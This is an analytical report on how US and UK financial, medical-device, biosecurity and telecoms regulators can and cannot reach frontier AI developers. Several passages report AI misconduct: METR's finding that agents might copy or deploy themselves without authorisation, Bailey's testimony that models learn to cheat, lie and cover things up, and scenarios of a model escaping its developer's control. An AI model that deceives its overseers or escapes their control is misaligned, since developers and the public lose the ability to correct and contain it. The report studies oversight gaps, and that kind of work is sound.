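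There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Under the old approach, a bank would usually test a model thoroughly before using it. That is difficult with a general-purpose model that its supplier keeps updating and that employees can use for almost anything. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, argues that no fixed framework could keep up and warns that long testing could leave a bank without AI tools that would help it resist cyberattacks.

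Critics accepted much of this but wanted something in place of the old guidance. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and a mistake can spread. The 2011 guidance fitted such networks poorly because it was written for individual models with named owners, but its withdrawal left banks to invent their own approach.

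Both writers think that banks' general duties still apply to generative AI. US supervisors can act against "unsafe or unsound" practices that endanger a bank, even if no specific rule forbids them. The agencies preserved this power in another footnote, where they wrote that ignoring the guidance would not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors, but that poor management of model risk still could if it broke the law or amounted to an unsafe or unsound practice. Patrick Harker (2026) likewise argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had tools they could use.

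The exclusion did not stop supervisors from looking at generative AI. By June examiners were raising AI with banks during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

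It is less clear how much examiners can do when they find a problem. In August the agencies issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which they presented as a way to focus on material financial risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported in October that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related dangers. A general duty is a weaker substitute for specific guidance if examiners also need a stronger case before they can object.

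### What came of the promise

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow. On 1 May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for a review of whether its AI guidance was "fit for the future".

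More than seven months after the promise, the OCC had still not listed any such request in its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which run to 2 December, or its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which run to 18 November. In September, the OCC asked for comments on how banks manage their suppliers, but that was a separate proposal.

State regulators moved first. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month a group of state attorneys general also warned Congress about AI's threat to the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

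On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its own examiners, mainly about the generative and agentic systems it had excluded in April. It replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence", following an executive order issued that autumn. The OCC suggested that controls should depend on what could go wrong and how independently a system can act, rather than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

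The reason given in April, that the technology was novel and fast-changing, looks incomplete. The OCC still described the technology that way in November, but it issued the framework anyway, calling it a "living document" and planning regular updates. Legal force doesn't explain the difference either, because neither the April guidance nor the framework sets enforceable standards, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms for the framework. The agencies' wider effort to reduce burdens on banks may have contributed to the April exclusion, and the autumn executive order, which the OCC cited in support of adopting AI, may have prompted the change.

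The OCC's exclusion turned out to be a delay of about six and a half months, though the agency then issued a document for examiners instead of the public consultation it had promised. This is faster than Buzbee's theory would suggest and closer to what Freeman and Spence found. The OCC's approach also fits Wilson's account, since the agency tells examiners to look at how AI affects familiar risks such as credit, compliance and operations rather than treat it as a separate category.

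Some of the suggested controls would help with a small-scale loss of control inside a bank. For its more autonomous systems, a bank might document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it and suspend the system. But the framework applies only to banks' use of AI in "normal-course business activities", so it does not cover a model on its developer's servers.

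## How financial regulators turned frontier AI into a question of bank resilience

In April 2026, US bank regulators excluded generative AI from their model guidance. The same month, the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Financial regulators have no general power over AI developers, but they supervise the banks that attackers might target with such a model. The UK authorities responded through the banks, and the Bank of England has published much of its reasoning.

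### From Mythos to a 2027 stress test

In the US, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos. In the UK, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company behind Mythos might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

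In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury asked firms to find and fix software flaws faster. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their warning that malicious use of frontier AI models would "amplify cyber threats" to firms, their customers and financial stability.

The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries and also had a briefing on the model. In June the board consulted on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, one of them on cyber risk. At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

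The Bank's main assessment came in July. Its Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, had judged that frontier AI could pose material risks to financial stability "through cyber and operational resilience channels", according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The July edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) contains the analysis behind that judgement.

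On 26 November, the Bank wrote that cyber and operational risks had become more prominent since July, as AI agents and freely downloadable models improved. It will include frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities are also preparing an exercise on how they would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

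### Three scenarios

In July the FPC thought the danger to finance depended on how much further the models improved, how quickly attackers gained access to them, and how quickly firms sped up their repairs. It combined these factors into three scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Main risk to finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Firms and their suppliers fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them | Constant repairs strain firms and cause some outages, and firms may come to depend on a few AI suppliers |
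| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but smaller suppliers and other sectors are less prepared | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, affects several financial firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve quickly, attackers gain access quickly and firms fall behind | Unfixed flaws pile up, and attacks could disrupt payments, trading and settlement across the system |

The FPC did not say how likely each scenario was. It expected attackers to gain access eventually, because they could steal a model, get around its safeguards, or wait for a freely downloadable one. The Bank of England cited evidence that downloadable models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

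In each scenario, the harm comes from people misusing AI or from firms struggling to keep up with repairs. None involves a model acting against its developer's wishes.

### How the recasting works

The Bank began by narrowing the danger to one effect, the faster discovery of software flaws, for which it had good evidence. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in a month, about 20 times its usual number.

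These uses were defensive, but they still create work for banks. A bank has to check that each flaw is real, find which of its systems contain it, then test and install a software patch. A rushed patch can cause an outage. The FPC therefore concluded that patching could become a source of systemic risk even if nobody attacked.

The Bank then addressed this effect through rules it already had. Under the UK's operational resilience rules, financial firms must be able to keep important services running, or restore them, in "severe but plausible" circumstances. In a letter to Parliament on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible. Banks could therefore have to do more under the same rules. Bailey also told firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing cyber threat.

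As a result, the tasks in the May statement were all for banks, insurers and the companies that run financial markets. Besides faster repairs, informed boards and closer monitoring of suppliers, the statement asked firms to restrict access to their networks, consider AI-based defences and be ready to recover quickly after an attack.

The Bank is considering whether to set higher expectations for the most important systems. For example, a firm might have to rebuild a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a substitute system that could provide a minimum service.

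The model's developer is not responsible for any of these tasks. The Bank of England wrote that the speed of repairs would also depend on "actors beyond regulated firms", including frontier AI developers, but it did not say what developers should do. Bailey described restricted access to the strongest models as an important part of managing the risk, but the Bank does not control that access. In the US, by contrast, the Commerce Department imposed an export-control order directly on Anthropic in June.

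The Bank also had evidence about autonomous replication, but used it only to assess cyber risk. In May the research organisation METR had reported that AI agents inside leading developers plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without authorisation, for instance by installing or copying themselves, but not to do so robustly. The Bank took this as a sign that models still struggled to work reliably and covertly, so they could not yet be relied on to attack well-defended targets. It did not discuss who should respond if an agent copied itself.

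This narrow focus follows from the FPC's legal role, which is mainly to identify and reduce systemic risks to protect "the resilience of the UK financial system". It also has practical advantages. The authorities issued their statement about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and it contained little that anyone could challenge in court. Being able to recover quickly from a cyberattack also helps protect a bank whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway AI system. But a bank's preparations do almost nothing to make a runaway system less likely.

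The FPC can make recommendations to the Treasury, so it could have gone further without stretching its powers by asking for legal duties on developers. That would have been a form of deferring, but the FPC's July assessment contains no such recommendation.

### The Bank's four areas of focus

The FPC has sorted the risks of AI in finance into four areas since April 2025. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed them in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The examples in this table show the limits of each area.

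| Area of focus | Example of a danger inside it | Example of a danger outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers | Many lenders use similar models and misjudge the same loans | A similar model gives dangerous advice to a hospital |
| AI in financial markets | Trading agents all sell at once and deepen a crash | An agent causes physical harm without moving markets |
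| Operational risks from AI suppliers | A supplier's outage stops work at several banks | A supplier's service runs smoothly but helps a customer design a weapon |
| The external cyber threat | Criminals use a model to attack banks | A developer loses control of a model that has not yet harmed any financial firm |

The first three areas concern the financial sector's own use of AI. Only the fourth, where the Bank placed Mythos, starts with the actions of outsiders. Catastrophic risks can fall into any of the four, but only once they affect finance. For example, if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked a payment network, it would count as an external cyber threat. If it attacked a water company, the Bank would mainly be concerned about the effect on borrowers and on services that banks need.

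The Bank could perhaps do more about loss of control without leaving finance. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, suggests that financial infrastructure could provide "chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling autonomous AI. An AI system that had copied itself to rented computers would need to pay for them, so a payment company might be able to spot it and cut off its money. If the Bank pursued this by placing duties on payment firms it already oversees, it would still be recasting. The defence would also be incomplete, since the system might use stolen accounts or persuade a person to pay.

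The Bank's official work has a different focus. Its staff are studying AI agents that make payments, but the July report concentrates on authorisation, fraud detection, liability and failed payments. The Bank is also working on Project Logos, a simulated market in which researchers can watch AI agents manage investments.

### Models that "learn to lie"

Bailey came closest to discussing loss of control on 14 July, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned him about the July report. He said of frontier systems that "they learn to cheat and they learn to lie", and that they cover things up (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He added that the companies developing the models had told the Bank this.

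Asked about the use of AI in finance, Bailey turned to legal liability. He said that if a bank sets up an AI agent to trade and the agent misbehaves, the bank has to be clear about who is responsible. An official in charge of AI safety might have asked next why models deceive people, how often they do it, and whether their developers can stop it.

John Grady, an MP and former lawyer, asked Bailey who that would be. Bailey reasoned from the ordinary law on agents, under which a person who appoints a human agent is liable for what the agent does within their instructions, and an agent who exceeds them is personally liable. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable. So Bailey thought the bank would probably be responsible for whatever its agent did, but he stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the courts had hardly tested the point. Grady asked him to follow up in writing.

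Liability is a sensible subject for a bank supervisor because a bank that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit what the agent can do and to avoid using it for some tasks. But this incentive works only if the bank can detect the deception, has a choice about using the model, and can afford the damage. Liability also gives a bank no influence over an agent that deceives its developer during testing, and Bailey suggested no new duty for the developer.

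By November the Bank was describing the problem more directly. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (Bank of England, 2026), the FPC wrote that recent incidents had illustrated "the challenges in aligning and controlling" both individual agents and groups of them. Aligning and controlling AI are concerns of AI safety researchers rather than bank supervisors. The FPC's next sentence, however, discussed the effect on cyber and operational risks and on the connections between financial firms. In its summary, the Bank acknowledged the problem of control but still treated it as a reason to worry about disruption in finance.

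### A perimeter that Parliament widened

Parliament gave the UK's financial regulators some power over technology companies when it created the critical third party regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Using that power involves no recasting or stretching, because the regulators did not have to reinterpret an older law.

The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury consults the supplier and the regulators first. Its first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the government's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They cover one cloud company from each of the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups.

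The Bank and the FCA oversee these companies jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The regulators can collect information, assess how well a company would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. Claims Journal (2024) reported that they could also ask for a "section 166" report, the kind of detailed review from inside a company that they already obtain from financial firms. A designated company must cooperate during incidents and document how it manages its risks.

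These powers cover only the important services that a company supplies to the financial sector, "not firms' wider operations". Google, for instance, develops frontier models, but the designation applies to the services its cloud company supplies to financial firms, so the regulators cannot use it as a general power to inspect how Google trains its models.

Banks must still check their suppliers and plan for failures. In the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, the regulators stressed that the regime does not replace the rules requiring firms to do this.

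The first designations came about three years after the Act and eighteen months after the detailed rules took effect. Even when a legislature acts, it can take years before a regulator has a company to oversee. The EU has a similar regime and had already designated 19 technology suppliers by the time the UK made its first designations, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

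### Could the Treasury designate a frontier developer?

The law allows the Treasury to designate an AI supplier as a critical third party if a failure of its services would put financial stability at risk, Breeden wrote in April. The supplier could be foreign, since Microsoft's designated company is Irish. The Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

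Financial firms already use models from a small number of developers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 76% of financial firms in a worldwide survey used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. But wide use alone doesn't meet the test. Four of the five most common uses were in the back office, where an outage might slow a bank down without threatening the financial system. A bank would also be less exposed if it could switch quickly to another developer's model.

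The case for designation would become stronger if banks relied on frontier models to defend themselves. The authorities have encouraged firms to consider AI-based defences, and the Bank acknowledged that depending on a few AI suppliers for them could create a new concentration of risk. Banks' use of these defences could therefore help bring frontier AI developers under the regulators' oversight.

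Suppose the Treasury designated Anthropic because many UK banks used its models to find and repair flaws. The regulators could ask how Anthropic would keep the service running if a data centre failed, test those plans, and require its help during an incident. They could probably also ask about the security of the models that banks use, since an attack on those models might interrupt the service.

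Questions about loss of control would be harder to justify. An AI agent running out of control inside Anthropic could damage the systems that serve banks, so the regulators might reasonably ask how the company would contain it. But they would have to connect each question to the service that banks receive. Demanding all of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons, or ordering it to stop training a new model, would go well beyond the regime's purpose.

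Designation would still give the regulators a legal right to some information they now get through voluntary contact. But it would not cover a developer with few financial customers, however dangerous its models, or a model that its developer had not yet offered to banks.

### "Wait and see"

In January 2026, before Mythos, the Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services that criticised what it saw as the authorities' "wait and see" approach. The committee recommended stress tests specifically for AI and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year.

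Breeden rejected the criticism on 1 April. Her letter listed several years of work: a discussion paper in 2022, principles on model risk in 2023, regular surveys of firms, meetings with banks and insurers, and a group of outside AI experts. The PRA had also made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. She said firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, and that the Bank would act when justified.

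Much of this work was collecting information and explaining existing rules. Whether it amounted to waiting depends on how much warning the Bank could expect before it had to act. Anthropic announced Mythos within days of the letter. In the 29 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) admitted, "We were surprised this Spring". The Bank had listed external cyber threats among its concerns a year earlier, so it foresaw the type of danger but not how soon it would arrive.

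Breeden also said in June that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) reported this as a possible shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were sufficient. But Breeden had said almost the same thing in October 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, and had concluded then that the Bank did not need to change its approach. This time, according to a longer extract published by the law firm Burges Salmon, she said more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed, and gave agents that shop and trade as examples. Such rules would still apply to the use of AI in finance.

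The Committee has since got part of what it asked for. The 2027 stress test will include frontier AI, and the Treasury designated the cloud companies well before the Committee's deadline. The Treasury had not designated any company specifically as an AI developer.

### How far supervisors lag behind

The Cambridge researchers also surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities around the world. Only 20% reported advanced use of AI in their own work, compared with 40% of the financial firms. Another 48% were still exploring AI or not using it. Nearly half said a lack of training or skilled staff was holding them back.

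These figures measure how much supervisors use AI, which is only a rough guide to how well they can oversee it. More worryingly, just 24% of the authorities collected data on AI use in the industry, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). In a separate study of 148 supervisors, cited in S&P Global's *Closing the gap*, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools.

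Supervisors elsewhere seem likely to take the same approach as the Bank. When the Cambridge researchers asked who should be accountable for AI, 38% of regulators chose the regulated financial firm, their most common answer. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. Fewer regulators (42%) than traditional financial institutions (60%) were worried about the loss of human oversight.

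The Bank of England is probably better prepared than most of these authorities. It has surveyed AI use in the industry every two years, and it can draw on the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. At the July hearing, the MP Bobby Dean asked whether the Bank had the staff and knowledge to hold the newly designated technology companies to account. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, answered that the PRA had "entire divisions" of specialists in operational resilience. That expertise suits overseeing cloud companies, but the regime does not require the PRA to judge how frontier models behave.

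## What health regulators can reach when authority depends on intended use

Financial regulators' powers mostly depend on which companies they supervise, while medical device regulators' powers depend on what a product's maker intends people to use it for. A company can therefore build one of the world's most capable AI models without making a medical device, but a start-up that puts the same model into a diabetes app may need permission to sell the app.

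### The intended-use test

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs. By statute, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can count as a device, but Congress has excluded some kinds, such as programs for hospital administration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the law also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

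"Intended use" means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it, as the agency told its outside advisers in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). According to the same briefing, foundation models (general-purpose models that other developers adapt) are generally not devices, because their makers do not give them a specific medical purpose. A product that uses one can still be a device.

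The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies a similar test, based on the purpose the manufacturer states in labels, instructions and promotional material. In a 2023 blog post, the agency wrote that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is.

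The diabetes app UpDoc is one product whose intended use brings it under FDA authority. The FDA cleared it in December 2025, and the company calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. A doctor sets an insulin plan for an adult with type 2 diabetes, and the patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

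The FDA reviewed UpDoc as an insulin product, and its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not contain the words "language model". The summary compares the app with an earlier insulin system, describes usability studies and software documentation, and requires future updates to keep the dosing logic deterministic.

Suppose that several products used the same underlying model. The FDA would treat them very differently:

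| Product | Medical device? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that happens to answer a question about insulin | Probably not | Its maker has not given it a medical purpose |
| The same chatbot, advertised as a way to set insulin doses | Probably | The advertising shows a medical purpose |
| An insulin app like UpDoc | Yes | Its maker sells it for managing a disease |
| A tool that only handles a hospital's insurance paperwork | Probably not | Congress excluded administrative software |
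| A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen | No, on that ground | Its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone |

The intended-use test works less well for generative AI than for older software, because a model can produce output its maker did not intend. The FDA gives the example of a tool that summarises a patient's appointment and adds a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned. The MHRA found the same problem in AI Airlock, its programme for trying out AI products under supervision. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output.

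The FDA could perhaps claim more power by arguing that general chatbots are medical devices. Under its regulations, one sign of intent is that a company knows people use its product for a purpose it does not advertise, and developers know that people ask general chatbots for diagnoses. This argument would stretch the regulations, and it would give the FDA authority mainly over medical advice, which is a small part of what a frontier model can do.

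### Recent FDA work on generative and agentic AI

The FDA has recently loosened its approach to low-risk products and sought advice on riskier ones. In November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. In January 2026, the agency updated its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software. Citeline's *Makary Touts ‘AI Revolution’ In Announcing Guidance Docs On Wellness Products* described the update as easing the path to market for low-risk AI.

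On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything. The agency restated that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted in Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

The FDA suggests judging a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Telling someone to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low risk, for example, but advising them whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk. An AI that starts a stroke treatment by itself is riskier still. The paper also lists other dangers, including false answers that sound convincing, uncertainty about what a product is for, and performance that gets worse in real use.

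The FDA would test a product somewhat as medical boards test doctors, rather than trying every possible input. It lists ten areas to examine, including whether the product recognises emergencies, flags uncertainty and stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it. For agents, the FDA would check whether they plan safely, detect tool failures and stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

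Those checks for agents could catch a small loss of control, such as an agent that changes a prescription after a doctor tells it to stop. But the FDA would test the finished product as its maker set it up, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A model that behaves well in an insulin app could behave badly when another company gives it a web browser and a bank account. The checks would not cover some agents at all, because the FDA says that not all agentic systems used in health care are devices.

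The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could work well for frequent, minor errors, since doctors can review a sample of answers and the company can correct the product. It is poorly suited to rare disasters, because the harm may be irreversible by the time monitoring detects it. The change might also require a new law. The FDA expressly declined to say whether its ideas fit its existing powers, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thought that its ideas for monitoring after sale might fall outside them.

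A voluntary "master file" is the proposal that comes closest to reaching frontier developers. A developer could confidentially give the FDA details of a model's design, training data, safeguards and known failures in health care, and device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. The FDA would not approve the model itself. It acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and the proposal would not compel them to. UK financial regulators, by contrast, can demand some information from designated technology suppliers.

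Any binding policy is probably a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and followed it with important guidance only years later. The FDA's new discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the FDA not to use the word "device" for tools outside the statutory definition.

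### No mention of loss of control

The FDA's 2024 briefing does not mention loss of control, autonomous replication or a model that resists correction. It comes closest in remarking that "emergent or unanticipated behavior" may be hard to evaluate before a product goes on sale. Detailed summaries of the FDA's August 2026 paper by Innolitics, Covington and Arnold & Porter (*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026) report no question about these subjects. The FDA does ask whether agents need extra oversight because they act in many steps, use outside tools and leave humans fewer chances to review their work.

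Neither document mentions a model escaping from its developer's servers, which is unsurprising because both are about medical devices. But they show that the FDA's main work on generative AI gives a frontier developer no reason to report such a danger to the agency.

The UK is considering bigger changes, also intended to benefit patients. The MHRA set up a national commission on AI in health care, which received 761 responses to its call for evidence. About 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In September 2026, the commission recommended introducing new models in stages, like learner drivers with L-plates, as the government explained in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

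The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the commission's remit as covering safe and effective products, accountability, transparency, clinical practice and oversight across the health system. The list does not include loss of control. The government has promised to respond separately to the recommendations.

### Biological weapons

Health departments already police one route to catastrophe, access to dangerous pathogens. In 1995, an American with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded by regulating transfers of such pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the controls to possession.

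Under these "select agent" rules, a laboratory must register before it can keep any of roughly 60 listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. They inspect laboratories and approve transfers in advance, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. The UK has a comparable system under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, but the Home Office and the police run it.

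The US government can extend its list of regulated pathogens and toxins fairly quickly. In November 2021, it added laboratory-made viruses that combine parts of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The rules also cover some genetic material, including DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not written instructions for making the virus.

Synthetic DNA offers a way around controls on physical samples. Canadian scientists demonstrated this when they built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Many DNA makers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and they can refuse the order.

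In the US, screening of DNA orders has relied on voluntary guidance and conditions on federal funding. The Department of Health and Human Services published the guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. A 2024 framework from the White House science office was to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen their orders, starting in late April 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August without a new version, leaving laboratories and DNA makers unsure which standard to follow.

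AI also makes screening harder. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening software missed the DNA that encoded them. The software's makers then improved it, but a small share of the redesigned sequences still got through.

The health rules cover several steps that someone would take to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, but not the first one:

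| Step | Main US health or research control | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Getting advice from an AI model | None of these rules | Nobody |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Screening, through voluntary guidance and funding conditions | DNA makers and federally funded buyers |
| Obtaining or storing a listed pathogen | Select agent rules | The laboratory and its staff |
| Sending it to someone else | Advance approval under the same rules | Sender and recipient |

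These later controls would still help if the advice came from a stolen model or one that anybody can download, because a person needs a pathogen as well as advice to infect anyone. But they work best against people who use established laboratories and suppliers. Someone working in secret may ignore the registration rules, and a new pathogen may not resemble anything on the lists.

Funding conditions are also easier to apply to AI than the select agent rules. The Institute for Law & AI ranks them among the more promising powers over frontier models. For example, the government could require a university to test a biology model for dangerous abilities before receiving a grant. But a private developer that takes no federal money could ignore the condition.

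### When the FDA claimed human cloning

The FDA has, at least once, claimed authority over an alarming new technology before Congress acted. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, soon said he planned to clone humans. In January 1998, the FDA's acting commissioner said the agency had jurisdiction. In a letter that October to the boards that review medical research, the agency said that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission first, and that it would not give permission while serious safety questions remained.

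The FDA claimed authority over human cloning under its existing powers over drugs and biological products. A drug can be any article that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body, and a biological product can be one that treats a disease or condition. On this theory, the cloned embryo was the product, and implanting it in a woman was an experiment that needed the same permission as a trial of a new drug.

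There were good reasons to doubt the FDA's claim to authority over human cloning. Embryos are not an obvious kind of drug, and the FDA had not required similar permission for ordinary IVF, which also involves implanting an embryo. The agency could object only to the risks of cloning, although many people opposed it on moral grounds. The FDA also made its claim by letter, without first consulting the public on a rule. Two years later, the Supreme Court rejected the agency's claim to authority over tobacco, which relied on the same legal wording about the structure and function of the body.

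No court ruled on the FDA's claim of authority over human cloning, but the claim had some effect. In 2001, FDA investigators visited a laboratory connected to a religious group that wanted to clone a person, and the scientist in charge agreed not to try it in the US while the legal position was unsettled. The House passed bans on human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not.

Congress later relied on the FDA's claim to control work on embryos. Starting in December 2015, it added a clause to annual spending laws barring the agency from considering applications for trials that would create a human embryo with deliberate, inheritable genetic changes. The clause works as a ban only if researchers need the FDA's permission to run such trials.

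A similar letter to a frontier AI developer would have a weaker legal basis, because implanting a cloned embryo at least affects a patient's body, while training a model involves no patient. The developer would probably also resist more. The people who wanted to clone humans were few and had little public support, while a large AI company could afford to go to court and would lose a great deal of money by waiting.

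## What telecoms regulators can reach when authority covers networks

Telecoms laws mainly apply to the companies that carry data, not to the computers that send and receive it. This limits regulators' control over frontier models, even though most people use them over a broadband or mobile connection and a model that escaped its developer would need a network to copy itself elsewhere.

### Carriers, broadband and the software on top

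The US Communications Act of 1934 gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) its strongest powers over "telecommunications services", such as ordinary phone calls, where a company carries a customer's message without changing it. The FCC has much less power over "information services", which generate, store or process information. For years, the agency switched broadband back and forth between the two categories. In January 2025 a federal appeals court, which no longer had to defer to the agency's interpretation of the law, held that broadband is an information service.

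The FCC's main powers therefore do not reach AI developers. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, a post by the open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that a chatbot does not offer telecommunications, and that even the broadband connection it runs over does not.

The FCC also has "ancillary" authority to regulate things adjacent to a communications service when that is necessary to carry out a duty from Congress. Courts have interpreted this authority narrowly. Judges struck down an FCC rule requiring television manufacturers to include copy protection, because the agency's authority did not extend to what happens before or after a transmission. A developer trains a model before any transmission to a user, and the user acts on the model's advice afterwards.

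The FCC can act when somebody uses AI to do something the agency already regulates. A 1991 law restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. The ruling restricted callers but put no duty on the companies that develop voice models.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which requires providers of public networks and services to identify and reduce the risk of security failures. Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of their turnover. It could use this duty to make phone companies prepare for AI-assisted hacking, much as the Bank of England did with banks. But the duty does not apply to a company that trains a model in its own data centre, because that company is a customer of the network.

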